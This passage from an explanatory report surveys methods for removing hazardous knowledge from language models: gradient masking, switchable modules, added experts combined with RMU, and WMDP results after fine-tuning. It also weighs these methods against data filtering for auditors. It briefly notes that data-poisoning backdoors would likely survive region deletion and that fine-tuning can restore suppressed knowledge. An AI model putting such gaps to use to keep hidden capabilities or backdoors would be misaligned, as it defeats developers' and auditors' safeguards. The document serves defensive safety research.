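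Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They measured how much new text would change each part of a trained model without masking. Spanish text would mostly change the reserved weights, and English text would mostly change the ordinary weights. The separation wasn't complete, since Spanish text would change the ordinary weights almost as much as English text would. The researchers think the direction of the changes may matter as well as their size.

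They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights. In a model with 64 million parameters, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100%, because the model would learn from all of it. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest model was still tiny.

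In a second test, the researchers removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. This was harder because articles on other subjects also contain biology. They compared masking with two filters, one that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general ability, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Masking also slowed training on general subjects by about 5% to 6%. Relearning biology to the level of an unfiltered model took 92 million tokens after masking or strict filtering, 85 million after ordinary filtering and 13 million after RMU.

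### Modules and removable experts

Roland and colleagues used the same idea to build a model whose abilities a developer can switch on and off. Each layer has a main MLP and several small extra ones, each for a different subject. In one model with 800 million parameters, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each subject separately, so one training run gives 16 possible models. A company could switch off virology for everyone except virologists.

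In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as never training the model on that module's subject. When the researchers removed half of the labels, the method worked better than filtering. To compare the two, they found the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicted the forbidden text as well as each model did. That point was 60% of the way through training for the model with modules and 85% for the filtered model. The 60% figure is high partly because much of what helps to predict a virology paper is ordinary English. The researchers used only about half a million tokens when they tried to restore the knowledge, so their results are weak evidence about an attacker with as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used.

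All of these methods require training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues extended the idea to already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added eight new experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts that were used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. During further training, the only MLPs that hazardous text could change were the new experts, and the model processed ordinary text without them. They then removed the new experts and used a light round of RMU to target the hazardous knowledge that remained.

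The results on WMDP's biology questions for Qwen3.5, where chance is 25%, show how much each step contributed:

| Version of the model | Before fine-tuning | After 250 million tokens of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| New experts cut out, no RMU | 62.9% | Not tested |
| New experts cut out, then RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| The same, but fine-tuned with the experts put back and then cut out again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

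Putting the new experts back into the cleaned model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they hold much of the knowledge. But removing them without RMU eliminated only about a third of the original model's score above chance, and the rest of the knowledge stayed in weights not reserved for it.

Jin and colleagues emphasize the last row, where the score rose by only about 10 points. That result requires the developer to fine-tune with the hazardous experts in place, so that those experts absorb any relevant updates. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the row above is more relevant to them. In that row, the score climbed back to 63.0%, almost exactly the score after cutting out the experts without RMU. The same thing happened with a second model, Intern-S2, while a third, Gemma 4, kept more of the benefit. Cutting out the experts seems to have removed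 some knowledge permanently, and RMU seems to have mostly hidden the rest.

The public version of Qwen3.5 also lost about 5 points on a test of general knowledge. Across the three models, most of the loss was in biology and health, the subjects closest to the one removed.

### A labelled region instead of a search

These methods appeal to auditors mainly because nobody has to read the entries. Instead of searching billions of unlabelled associations, an auditor can delete a known region and test what the model can still do. If restoring the region brings the knowledge back, as it did in Qwen3.5, that is good evidence of where the knowledge was stored. These methods also avoid the objection that a memorized table has no explanation shorter than the table itself, because the developer only needs to know which part to remove.

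However, how well the region captures hazardous knowledge depends on the labels, because people have to decide beforehand which text is hazardous. The training procedure can isolate any labelled subject, and Roland and colleagues used it on children's stories about aliens as well as on virology. Knowledge from unlabelled text ends up in the same region only if that text is similar enough to the labelled text to activate the same units. A few hundred poisoned documents that link an arbitrary phrase to a payload resemble no labelled subject, so they would probably train the ordinary weights, and the backdoor would remain after the region was deleted.

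Labels also don't stop a model from drawing conclusions. In the cheese example, a filter that removed every text about cheese would leave the facts about acids and proteins, which appear in chemistry textbooks. A stricter filter could remove chemistry too, but the model would then be useless for chemistry. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. Developers also can't easily choose which harmless facts to leave out. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), filtering is one of the most durable defences available, but researchers have not established which training content leads to which capabilities.

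Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce. They call filtering training data an effective way to limit some undesired capabilities, and a promising one for models with public weights because it makes them harder to tamper with. They also warn that filtering is expensive at scale, makes errors and can lower the quality of the data. It is harder when the text is in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on context. They judge that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

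An outside auditor cannot easily tell from a low WMDP score whether the developer filtered the training text or only suppressed the answers. Fine-tuning a copy of the model can help distinguish the two, as it did with RMU. The auditor would still need the training records to find out which subjects the developer labelled and how many hazardous documents the classifier missed.
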